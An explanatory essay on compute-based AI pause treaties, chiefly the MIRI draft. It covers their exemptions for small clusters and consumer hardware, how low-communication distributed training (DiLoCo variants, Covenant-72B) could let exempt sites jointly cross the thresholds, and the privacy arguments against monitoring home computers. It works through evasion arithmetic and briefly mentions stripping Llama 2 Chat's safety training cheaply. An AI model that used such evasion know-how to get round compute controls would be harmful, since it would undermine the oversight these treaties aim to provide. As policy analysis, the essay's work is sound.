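# Consumer and small-cluster exemptions in compute-based AI pause treaties

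## What a compute-based pause bans and what it leaves unmonitored

A compute-based pause treaty is a proposed international agreement to stop the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train a model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on a large body of data. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips for training, so the draft treaties combine a limit on training with monitoring of chips. Hardware below a set size is exempt from registration and inspection. The exemption covers both home gaming computers and small clusters of AI chips, such as those in a university laboratory.

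This sub-threshold exemption makes a treaty easier to accept. It also leaves a loophole, because many small sites, each exempt on its own, could try to train one model together over ordinary networks. Most of the debate about this loophole concerns one example agreement, published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement, "the MIRI draft" from here on, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods.

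### Why the drafts count operations

Besides capping compute, the draft treaties forbid dangerous capabilities directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit human-level AI by name, and the first article of the MIRI draft prohibits superintelligence however it is reached. These bans are hard to apply in time because nobody can tell from a planned training run what the finished model will be able to do, and by the time it can be tested, it can also be copied. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the conference version of the MIRI draft, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they take that as a reason to set the compute limit low.

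The amount of computing, by contrast, is a number that a developer can work out beforehand. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its December 2024 model, DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training compute comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek set this figure when it chose the sizes of the model and dataset, before anyone could test what the model would do.

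Compute is also attractive to regulate because it comes from physical objects. Software is easy to copy and hard to trace, whereas AI chips are expensive and very few companies help make them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses. Inspectors could therefore check compliance with a limit on training, at least for large runs, by finding the chips and looking at what they do.

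FLOP is a crude proxy for danger. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a threshold that is safe today may be unsafe in five years. To address this, Miotti proposes a review conference at least once a year. The MIRI draft allows the head of the coalition's technical body to make an immediate thirty-day change to a threshold when delay would be a security risk. It also restricts research into better training methods.

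### The thresholds

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, its Strict Threshold. Developers must report runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP in advance and give the coalition's staff access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. The technical body may request copies of the model during training and can order a halt if it sees something worrying. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission.

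The draft sets a separate limit for existing models, banning further training (post-training) above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many of them had released the weights (the files that hold the trained parameters) for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those files, but this limit restricts how much people can build on them.

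These thresholds are deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are openly available models from 2025, and they used about four and five times the ban threshold. The May 2026 summary keeps all three numbers unchanged.

The MIRI draft grew out of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The table compares both drafts with Miotti's treaty and three pieces of ordinary regulation that also use training compute as a trigger: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

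| Text | Status | Duties begin at | Ban begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Proposal, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP (regulation and safeguards) | 10^24 FLOP |
| If Anyone Builds It | Proposal, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP (report before training) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training |
| MIRI draft | Proposal, November 2025 | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP (extra duties for the most powerful general models) | No compute ban |
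| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 FLOP (transparency about safety) | No compute ban |
| US order 14110 | Revoked | 10^26 FLOP (reports to the government) | No compute ban |

The regulations let a company train at any scale if it meets certain duties above a very high compute threshold, whereas the treaties forbid training at a hundredth of California's threshold. The treaties also differ from each other in ways that aren't visible from their thresholds alone. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit operations as its standard and counts faster 8-bit operations at full value, so a developer who computes at lower precision gains speed but no extra allowance. The If Anyone Builds It draft has a laxer approval procedure than MIRI's, since thirty days of silence from the international agency count as consent. Miotti sets no minimum size for monitored hardware.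 States would report "large concentrations" of advanced chips, so someone else would have to define where the exemption ends.

None of the three treaties is in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the political will for theirs does not yet exist, and they propose reaching the treaty in stages. MIRI describes a modest first step in which the United States and China jointly commit not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each starts to track its own chips. MIRI responds to the criticism that this is unrealistic by saying that political will has often been absent until a crisis created it. That may be true, and it is a reason to have a text ready, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will sign it.

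### Which chips the inspectors would see

The MIRI draft requires governments to monitor covered chip clusters, which it defines as any set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Governments would have 120 days to locate every covered cluster within their borders and gather it into declared facilities. They would then keep a register of the chips and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building make a covered cluster, but two do not, because they reach the threshold without exceeding it. The threshold was set at 16 partly to spare hobbyists and partly because smaller sets are hard to find.

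Deciding what counts as one set of chips is less simple than counting them. The draft offers three tests, and passing any one is enough:

- The chips are in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.
- The chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

The last test sets no minimum connection speed and no maximum distance. Two laboratories on different continents, with ten H100s each and a slow connection between them, would own a covered cluster while they jointly trained one model.

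This part of the text has changed since November 2025. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second trigger, based on the chips' total memory, to address training spread over many sites.

### Exempt from monitoring, still under the ban

Under the exemption in Article V(2) of the MIRI draft, chips that do not belong to a covered cluster may stay outside declared facilities, provided that their owners do not combine or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The next paragraph forbids governments from splitting a large cluster into pieces small enough to be exempt. The draft's definition of a training run covers any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, wherever the machines are. Because the ban applies to training runs while monitoring applies to hardware,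 a run on unmonitored hardware can be just as illegal as one in a declared data centre.

A thousand home computers training one model together over the internet would have the capacity of about 100 to 330 H100s, since MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Because they are performing one workload together, they would count under the third test as a covered cluster, six to twenty times over the limit, that nobody has declared. The participants would break the treaty as soon as they linked up, even if the training run was tiny, and would break it again if the run passed 10^24 FLOP.

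Nobody would be monitoring these home computers, because each is exempt on its own and so appears on no inspector's list. A network of them becomes a covered cluster only through something its owners do in private. The draft does call on governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require every chip to be registered, on the expectation that few powerful ones will be unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. That expectation applies to data-centre chips outside the clusters, not to home computers, which were never registered.

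### How long sixteen chips would take

How much this matters depends first on what exempt hardware can do by itself, and the drafters' own calculation is short enough to repeat:

time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the number of operations that one chip could perform each second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the fraction of that which it achieves in practice. An H100 manages about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, double its 16-bit speed. The drafters assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, and the thresholds follow by division:

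| Threshold | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on post-training) | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) | 2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 20 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | 200 years |

The drafters give the first and third results and conclude that reaching the Monitored Threshold on undeclared chips is feasible, but reaching the banned level is somewhat impractical. Every figure doubles at 16-bit precision, so two years is near the fast end.

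The weakest point in the draft's arithmetic is that a single exempt cluster could exceed the limit on further training in 73 days, without any distributed training. The cluster could start from a downloaded model whose original training used more compute than the ban allows.

The two years look less reassuring under a pause than they do today, when models go out of date within months and a two-year run would waste electricity. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement could last for decades, and the legal frontier would barely move during that time, so a violator could take two years without being overtaken. He would still have to keep a cluster running unnoticed for that long, and the resulting model would be of a size already public in 2025, though perhaps better if training methods had improved in the meantime.

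A single small cluster hardly matters for regulations with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The exemption is a problem for treaties because their thresholds are so low.

Several clusters working together could train a model faster, because training time falls as chips are added. Twenty-four exempt clusters would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if they worked together without any loss. The thousand home computers would need between five weeks and four months. Both figures assume that utilisation stays at 50% when the chips are far apart. Ordinarily it would fall sharply, because machines that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data. MIRI acknowledges that developers have generally considered consumer-grade internet connections too slow for this to be practical. Newer methods loosen that constraint. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a simulation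 study, concludes that distributed training can cross the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, though its central estimates extrapolate from experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters.

### Small clusters and consumer devices

The MIRI draft does not exempt consumer hardware as such. Its definition of an AI chip includes all graphics processors and any hardware that people could repurpose for AI, so a warehouse full of gaming cards would be a covered cluster. A gaming card at home goes unmonitored only because it has too little computing power to count as one.

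A cluster of sixteen H100 data-centre chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens it to what a well-funded university laboratory has. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and a violator would need only a few dozen such clusters to amass a lot of computing power. But these chips would be traceable, because the draft treaty calls for governments to monitor sales of anything above one H100-equivalent.

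The typical gaming card or home computer is below even that line. It takes about 50 to 160 of them to match the speed of one exempt cluster, and each has less memory than a data-centre chip and connects over household internet. A violator would have to buy a great many or get their owners to cooperate. But people already own vast numbers of them, and under the MIRI draft a shop would not have to report selling another.

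## How one model is trained across many separate sites

Distributed training spreads one training run over several sites connected by ordinary networks. It is usually called decentralised when many independent owners supply the hardware. AI companies already link their own data centres for single runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Start-ups have trained smaller models over the public internet. The amount of data that machines must exchange during training is an obstacle for both groups.

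### What ordinary training sends

In the simplest form of large-scale training, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica. At every step, each replica processes its own batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors on that batch. The replicas exchange and average their gradients, then all apply the same change. This keeps them identical, so the result is the same as if one enormous machine had processed all the batches.

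A gradient is as long as the model itself. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each number takes 2 bytes, a replica sends about 200 gigabytes (GB) per exchange. That takes 4 seconds over a 400 Gbit/s data-centre link. Over a 100 Mbit/s internet connection it takes far longer:

200 GB × 8 bits per byte / 100 Mbit/s = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The replica would have to do this at every step, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a larger model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, this way would take about 5,000 years at 60 Mbit/s, its figure for a typical home upload speed.

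### Training apart and averaging now and then

Low-communication training gets round this by letting the sites work alone for long stretches. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. One round has five steps:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ, and takes its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its replica for H steps in the usual way, without contacting the others.
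3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights: Δₘ = θ − θₘ for site m.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M, where M is the number of sites.
5. An outer update uses Δ to change the starting weights. Every site copies the result and begins the next round.

The difference in step 3 combines H steps of learning into one list of numbers, no longer than a single gradient. If step 5 only subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of all the sites' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, so changes that repeatedly go in the same direction build up. This produces a much better model than plain averaging.

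Kryś and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60. Sites that exchange at every step would compute for only 6.25% of the time, while sites that exchange every 500 steps would compute for over 97% of it. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments lost only a little quality at that interval.

For the 100-billion-parameter model, sites have to send smaller messages as well as wait longer between them. A cluster of sixteen H100s running at half its 8-bit speed takes about 15 seconds for a step of 400,000 tokens. Five hundred steps would take about two hours, and the site would then spend 4.4 hours sending the result.

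### Making the exchange smaller

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the method in three ways. Sites exchange the model's layers in fragments, one at a time on a fixed schedule, which removes the bursts of traffic without changing the total volume. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it when it arrives. They also round each number in the update to 4 bits.

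They tested the combined method on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens of text. The two replicas exchanged 11 terabytes during the run, compared with 4,418 for ordinary training, and the finished models performed about equally well. The largest model in their experiments had 4 billion parameters, again with two replicas. Their bandwidth figures for larger models come from a simulation. In it, sites training a model of up to 100 billion parameters need 1 to 5 Gbit/s to spend 95% of their time computing, compared with 100 to 300 Gbit/s for ordinary training. Even 1 Gbit/s is ten times the speed of the connection in the example.

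The overlap may also be more fragile than it looks. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it without the other two changes. The overlap saved almost no time on slow connections, and training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down within about 900 steps when the overlap was five steps, the most that Douillard and colleagues recommend. The method's stability seems to depend on dividing the model into fragments.

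Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes the need to wait for every site by using a central server that collects fragments from whichever sites are ready. The server waits briefly for slower sites, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends out the updated fragment. A site that fails misses some updates and catches up later. The team trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight replicas and matched ordinary training at each size. They also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run without losing quality, although the slowest replicas trailed the fastest by 18%.

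A further test simulated failures at the rate expected from 1.2 million chips. The system kept 88% of its capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop and re-add failed machines. Google is interested in the system for very large data centres, but a network of scattered owners would also need to tolerate unreliable and mismatched machines.

The largest reductions in data sent between sites come from leaving out most of each update. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. The site rounded each of these to 2 bits and added 12 bits to record its position. Each block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for sending all 4,096 numbers at 4 bytes each, a 146-fold reduction.

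Throwing away 63 of every 64 numbers ought to ruin the training, and in simpler tests such shortcuts do serious damage. Douillard and colleagues found that dropping values hurt the model significantly more than rounding them, and when the Decoupled DiLoCo Team rounded to 2 bits, their model's error rose by 32%. The run that Lidin and colleagues describe gets away with it, probably because of error feedback. Each site keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round's update:

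sent = compress(Δ + 0.95 × leftover)

new leftover = Δ + 0.95 × leftover − sent

If a parameter's updates are small but point in the same direction every round, they add up in the leftover until the total is large enough to send. Very little information is permanently lost, though some of it arrives late.

The table applies these methods to the 100-billion-parameter model. In every row but the first, sites train for 100 steps (about 25 minutes) between exchanges.

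| Method | Sent per exchange | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Exchange takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200 GB | 4.4 hours | Every 15 seconds of computing |
| DiLoCo | 200 GB | 4.4 hours | Every 25 minutes of computing |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers | 50 GB | 1.1 hours | Every 25 minutes of computing |
| DiLoCo, largest values only, with error feedback | 2.7 GB | 3.6 minutes | Every 25 minutes of computing |

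The last row shows a 73-fold saving, half of the published 146, because the example starts from 2-byte numbers. This saving applies only to sending. In the Covenant design, every site also downloads every other site's update, so with twenty sites each would download nineteen 2.7 GB files, which takes more than an hour at 100 Mbit/s. A central server that combined and compressed the updates first would avoid most of this downloading. Without one, the download limits how many sites can take part on slow connections.

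### Copies that drift apart

Low-communication training produces a different model from ordinary training because the replicas train on different text between exchanges, so their weights diverge. Longer gaps between exchanges increase the divergence, but moderate gaps do little harm to performance. In tests by Douillard and colleagues, replicas that exchanged every 30 steps did as well as ordinary training. Exchanging every 100 steps gave slightly worse results for small models, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

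The number of replicas is a bigger worry. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that updates from different sites point in directions nearly at right angles to each other. The average of M such updates is only about 1/√M as long as each of them, so with sixteen sites the average step is a quarter as long as a single site's update. The team corrected for this by averaging lengths and directions separately, which restores the size of the step but doesn't bring the updates' directions closer together. Going from two replicas to eight made no clear difference to the team's 2-billion-parameter model. At sixteen, its average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 33.6, while its score on text held steady.

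Epoch AI takes its estimate of the efficiency loss from a 2025 study of DiLoCo's scaling laws by Charles and colleagues. Going from one replica to eight had the same effect on quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same quality. Epoch calls this extrapolation naive, and it extends results from a handful of replicas across three orders of magnitude.

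Kryś and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same study, in which DiLoCo improved relative to ordinary training as models grew and overtook it in some settings. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found a similar pattern with more data. After 1.3 trillion tokens, their 2-billion-parameter model scored 64.9 on text, compared with 64.5 for ordinary training.

These findings are compatible. The penalty for using a given number of replicas is smaller for larger models, but for any given model it grows with the number of replicas. Published experiments suggest a modest penalty for a dozen or so well-equipped sites, but none has tested thousands of small ones. The simulation study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treats averaging as the largest source of waste in most of its runs. This favours networks with a few strong sites over networks with many weak ones, and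 therefore small clusters of data-centre chips over home computers.

### Models too large for one site

Every site in a DiLoCo run must hold a complete replica of the model, and training takes much more memory than storing the finished model. Douillard and colleagues count 4 bytes per parameter for the weights and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the standard optimiser. The gradient adds another 2 to 4, bringing the total to 14 to 16 bytes per parameter. DiLoCo also needs the starting weights and the outer momentum, but a site can keep those in ordinary computer memory and load only the fragment due for exchange, which adds about 2%.

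Training a 100-billion-parameter model therefore takes 1,400 to 1,600 GB of memory. The largest exempt H100 cluster has sixteen chips and 1,280 GB, which is slightly too little for that model but enough for one of about 80 to 91 billion parameters. A graphics card with 24 GB can train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters.

Memory is a harder limit for "mixture-of-experts" models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Training compute depends only on the 37 billion parameters used per token, but the site has to store all 671 billion. At the same 14 to 16 bytes per parameter, this takes at least 9,400 GB, which is more than the combined memory of seven such clusters. Many of the most efficient recent models have this design, which would be hard to copy on a network of small sites.

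Adding sites to a DiLoCo run adds computing power but does not raise the maximum model size. A network of many small sites therefore overtrains, meaning it trains a small model on far more text than is efficient for its size, and most of the extra computing does little to improve the model's quality.

Pipeline parallelism removes the limit by splitting the model's layers among machines. The first machine runs a batch of text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, or activations, to the second, and so on to the end. Gradients then travel back along the same chain. No machine needs memory for the whole model, but data now crosses every boundary at every step, and the waiting that DiLoCo removed comes back. The volume in each direction is:

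width of the model × tokens in the batch × bytes per number

The Covenant model has a width of 8,192, and each site processed about 393,000 tokens per step. If two machines split that work at 2 bytes per number, they would send 6.4 GB in each direction at every step, and each transfer would take 8.6 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The compressed DiLoCo update for the same model is about 2 GB and is sent once every thirty steps.

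Activations can be compressed too. Epoch AI reports that the start-up Pluralis Research shrank them up to a hundredfold, which would cut the 8.6 minutes to about 5 seconds. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers. Larger models also suit pipelines better, because doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, which leaves more time to send each unit of data.

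A network can combine the two methods by grouping machines into pipelines that each hold one replica, and running DiLoCo between the pipelines. This leaves fewer replicas to average and allows each to be larger. But machines sit idle while they wait for their neighbours, and the compression loses some quality at every boundary, though it is uncertain how much it loses in a long pipeline. In the simulation study's pessimistic case, splitting a model into eight stages wastes 44% of the computing.

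### The record over the internet

The start-up Prime Intellect showed that DiLoCo works outside a laboratory when it trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Training the 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the Monitored Threshold. Up to fourteen sites took part, each with eight H100s, half the number at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft. The sites trained for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates rounded to 8 bits. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 8.3 minutes on average when the most sites were taking part, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. Epoch AI puts the exchange at 7 minutes.

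Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. It has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In May 2026 the simulation study called it the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips could join without approval, and a blockchain scheme paid contributors after software tested whether their updates improved the model. At least 70 participants contributed during the run. In an average round, 24 sites submitted updates and the system used 17 of them.

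The table compares these runs with two models trained in conventional data centres and with Consilience, another decentralised run, by the start-up Nous Research. Lidin and colleagues tested all five models themselves. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Trained in | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Many sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
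| Consilience (first run) | Many sites | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Many sites | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

The first two decentralised models were weak for their compute. INTELLECT-1 scored below Meta's Llama 2 7B, which used about 40% more compute, on all seven tests in the comparison, and Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B is the first in the table to perform about as well as data-centre models of similar compute. It beat K2 on three of the seven tests and lost on four, mostly by small margins. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipe, and a final phase on higher-quality data added nearly five points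 to Covenant-72B's MMLU score. Even so, the distance between the sites clearly did not do severe damage to the model's performance. The data-centre models it matched were already old, however, with Llama 2 dating from 2023.

Covenant's sites computed for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds on everything else, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give this result for connections of at most 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, but downloading sixteen other updates of 2 GB each in 70 seconds requires almost 4 Gbit/s. The numbers would roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a site's eight chips. If it applied to the whole site, an exchange would take about eleven minutes, and the sites would be computing for nearer two-thirds of the time.

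The 94.5% is also different from the utilisation in the drafters' formula, which is the share of a chip's rated speed that training uses. Each site ran thirty steps of 393,000 tokens in 20 minutes, or about 4.3 × 10^15 operations a second. Eight B200s are rated at about 18 × 10^15 at 16-bit precision, so the chips ran at roughly a quarter of their rated speed even while computing, and the drafters assumed half. Some of the shortfall may be slack in the fixed 20-minute window, which a better-organised run might recover, but estimates that assume 50% across many sites are optimistic compared with the largest run examined here.

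Further training of an existing model is easier to spread across sites. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and machines that do only that exchange no gradients and need only enough memory to run the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model in this way. Kryś and colleagues note that the resulting model appears to be worse than the original, for unclear reasons. The method still matters for the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training, because slow connections hinder it least.

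According to Epoch AI, the compute used by the largest decentralised runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, but at the end of that period they still used only about a thousandth as much as the largest models. Under a pause, the comparison with the Strict Threshold matters more, and Covenant-72B used about half the compute needed to reach it. Its 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes took three months in total, so roughly another hundred days at the same pace would have taken it over the limit. The run's hardware was slightly too powerful to be exempt, because eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, two more than the exemption allows.

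## The case for leaving small and consumer hardware unmonitored

The MIRI drafters kept the exempt cluster size small partly because people might try to train a model across several exempt clusters. They still exempted clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents, partly because they doubt inspectors could find anything smaller and partly because they think governments should stay out of people's home computers. Researchers who designed milder forms of compute regulation in 2023 and 2024 gave similar advice.

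### Why sixteen

Ordinary people would find it hard to break the draft's rules by accident, since very few own $500,000 worth of AI chips. The same was true of an earlier version of the treaty with a stricter limit, which *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) put at eight H100-equivalents, costing $200,000 to $300,000. Scher expected the owners of that much hardware to be mostly companies, which would either obey the law or employ somebody willing to report them.

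The training thresholds also leave room for hobbyists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that ordinary users should not be able to cross the 10^22 FLOP line through normal computing. At the paper's assumed speed, a single H100 would need 117 days of continuous training to reach it. A typical home computer, with a tenth to a third of the capacity, would need one to three years.

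Folding@home, a science project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, is the one exception, and the drafters probably did not intend it. The draft counts graphics cards as AI chips, and the project networks volunteers' cards to work on one job. On a literal reading, the volunteers therefore own a covered cluster that governments must gather into declared facilities. A short clause for scientific computing would fix this.

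Smaller clusters are also harder to find. The drafters think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their schedule for registering clusters reflects this. The last column of the table shows how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the Strict Threshold by itself.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time to 10^24 FLOP alone |
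|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

The two columns nearly match, so inspectors would reach each size of cluster at about the time an owner who started training on the first day would cross the limit. By this reasoning, a single chip can stay unregistered because it would take 32 years to reach the Strict Threshold. But its owner could break the treaty much sooner by training past 10^22 FLOP without approval (117 days) or past the post-training limit (about three years). The drafters list eleven ways of finding chips and rate none of them useful against a single chip.

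The schedule conflicts with Article V of the treaty. Article V gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster, but the schedule allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. MIRI also admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. The drafters estimate that, as clusters shrink, detection stops working somewhere between 1,000 and 100 chips. They set the limit lower than that because 100 unmonitored chips could reach the ban's compute threshold in four months. They stopped at 16 because smaller clusters would be even harder to monitor and would take longer to reach the threshold.

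The drafters project that governments would register most AI chips early, even though most clusters would come later, because a few very large data centres hold most of the world's chips. This offers some reassurance about what inspectors would miss. But the danger from unmonitored chips in small clusters depends on their absolute number as well as their share of the total. The drafters make the same argument about unmonitored chips when they explain why governments must track down old chips as well as new ones.

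If a limit of sixteen H100-equivalents proved too generous, the coalition could lower it under the same thirty-day emergency power that covers the training thresholds. A lasting change would need the approval of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The drafters mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible next step. Lowering the limit would help with data-centre chips, because governments would already have made some effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and would know where to start looking. It would help much less with gaming cards, because nobody would have kept a list of their owners.

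### What one small cluster could produce

The drafters judge that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. This judgement supports the Monitored Threshold better than it supports the exempt cluster size, because sixteen H100s can do that much training in a week. In six months the same chips could reach 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and in 350 days they could match the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Covenant-72B.

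Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which people have been able to download since 2023. A single exempt cluster would need more than six years to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, and that model would not fit in the cluster's memory anyway. MIRI does not regard models of that generation as dangerous in the sense relevant to the treaty. With mid-2025 training methods, one exempt cluster is therefore far from producing anything the drafters fear, and a much lower limit would sacrifice useful research for little extra safety.

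A small model can still do other kinds of harm. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. They worry that later biological models of that size could help someone identify a new pathogen. They also describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. They conclude that rules about computing hardware cannot reliably cover such small uses, and that governments need different policies for them.

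Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes the same position. He accepts that a small model could guide a terrorist's drone, but leaves that problem to other laws. His proposal covers only the large training runs that create the most capable models. This is a reasonable division of labour for a treaty about superintelligence, but it uses "innocuous" in a narrow sense, since small models can still be used to cause harm.

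The earlier writers also relied on an argument that would not hold under a pause. Sastry and colleagues accept that training a model to any given level of capability gets cheaper every year. They think compute regulation can still work as long as larger runs keep producing better models, because a few companies with enormous data centres will stay ahead of small developers. Under a pause those companies stop advancing, so every improvement available to small developers brings them closer to the frontier. The risk then depends on whether a small cluster can reach a dangerous level of capability at all, which the leaders' advantage does not rule out.

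### Keeping inspectors out of homes

Defenders of the exemption think governments shouldn't monitor home computers even if they could. Shavit writes that enforcing training rules on all hardware would require surveilling and policing people's personal computers, "which would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The MIRI drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

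In Shavit's design, data-centre chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory, and inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and compare these copies with the owner's training records. A company whose business is training models could accept this, especially as the design keeps its data and models confidential. But on a home computer, the graphics card's memory holds data from whatever the owner is doing, such as playing a game or editing family photographs. A system that looked for hidden training on private machines would have to record or interpret some of that activity, for millions of people who have never trained a model.

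The objection is also political. Shavit observes that a system unable to prevent small-scale training gives an authoritarian government less to abuse. Sastry and colleagues warn more generally that companies could use central control over computing to capture their regulators, and that governments could use it to suppress dissent. Hackers could also target remote shut-off switches or a central record of who owns which chips. Leaving small hardware unmonitored limits all of these risks without requiring anyone to trust the government's good intentions.

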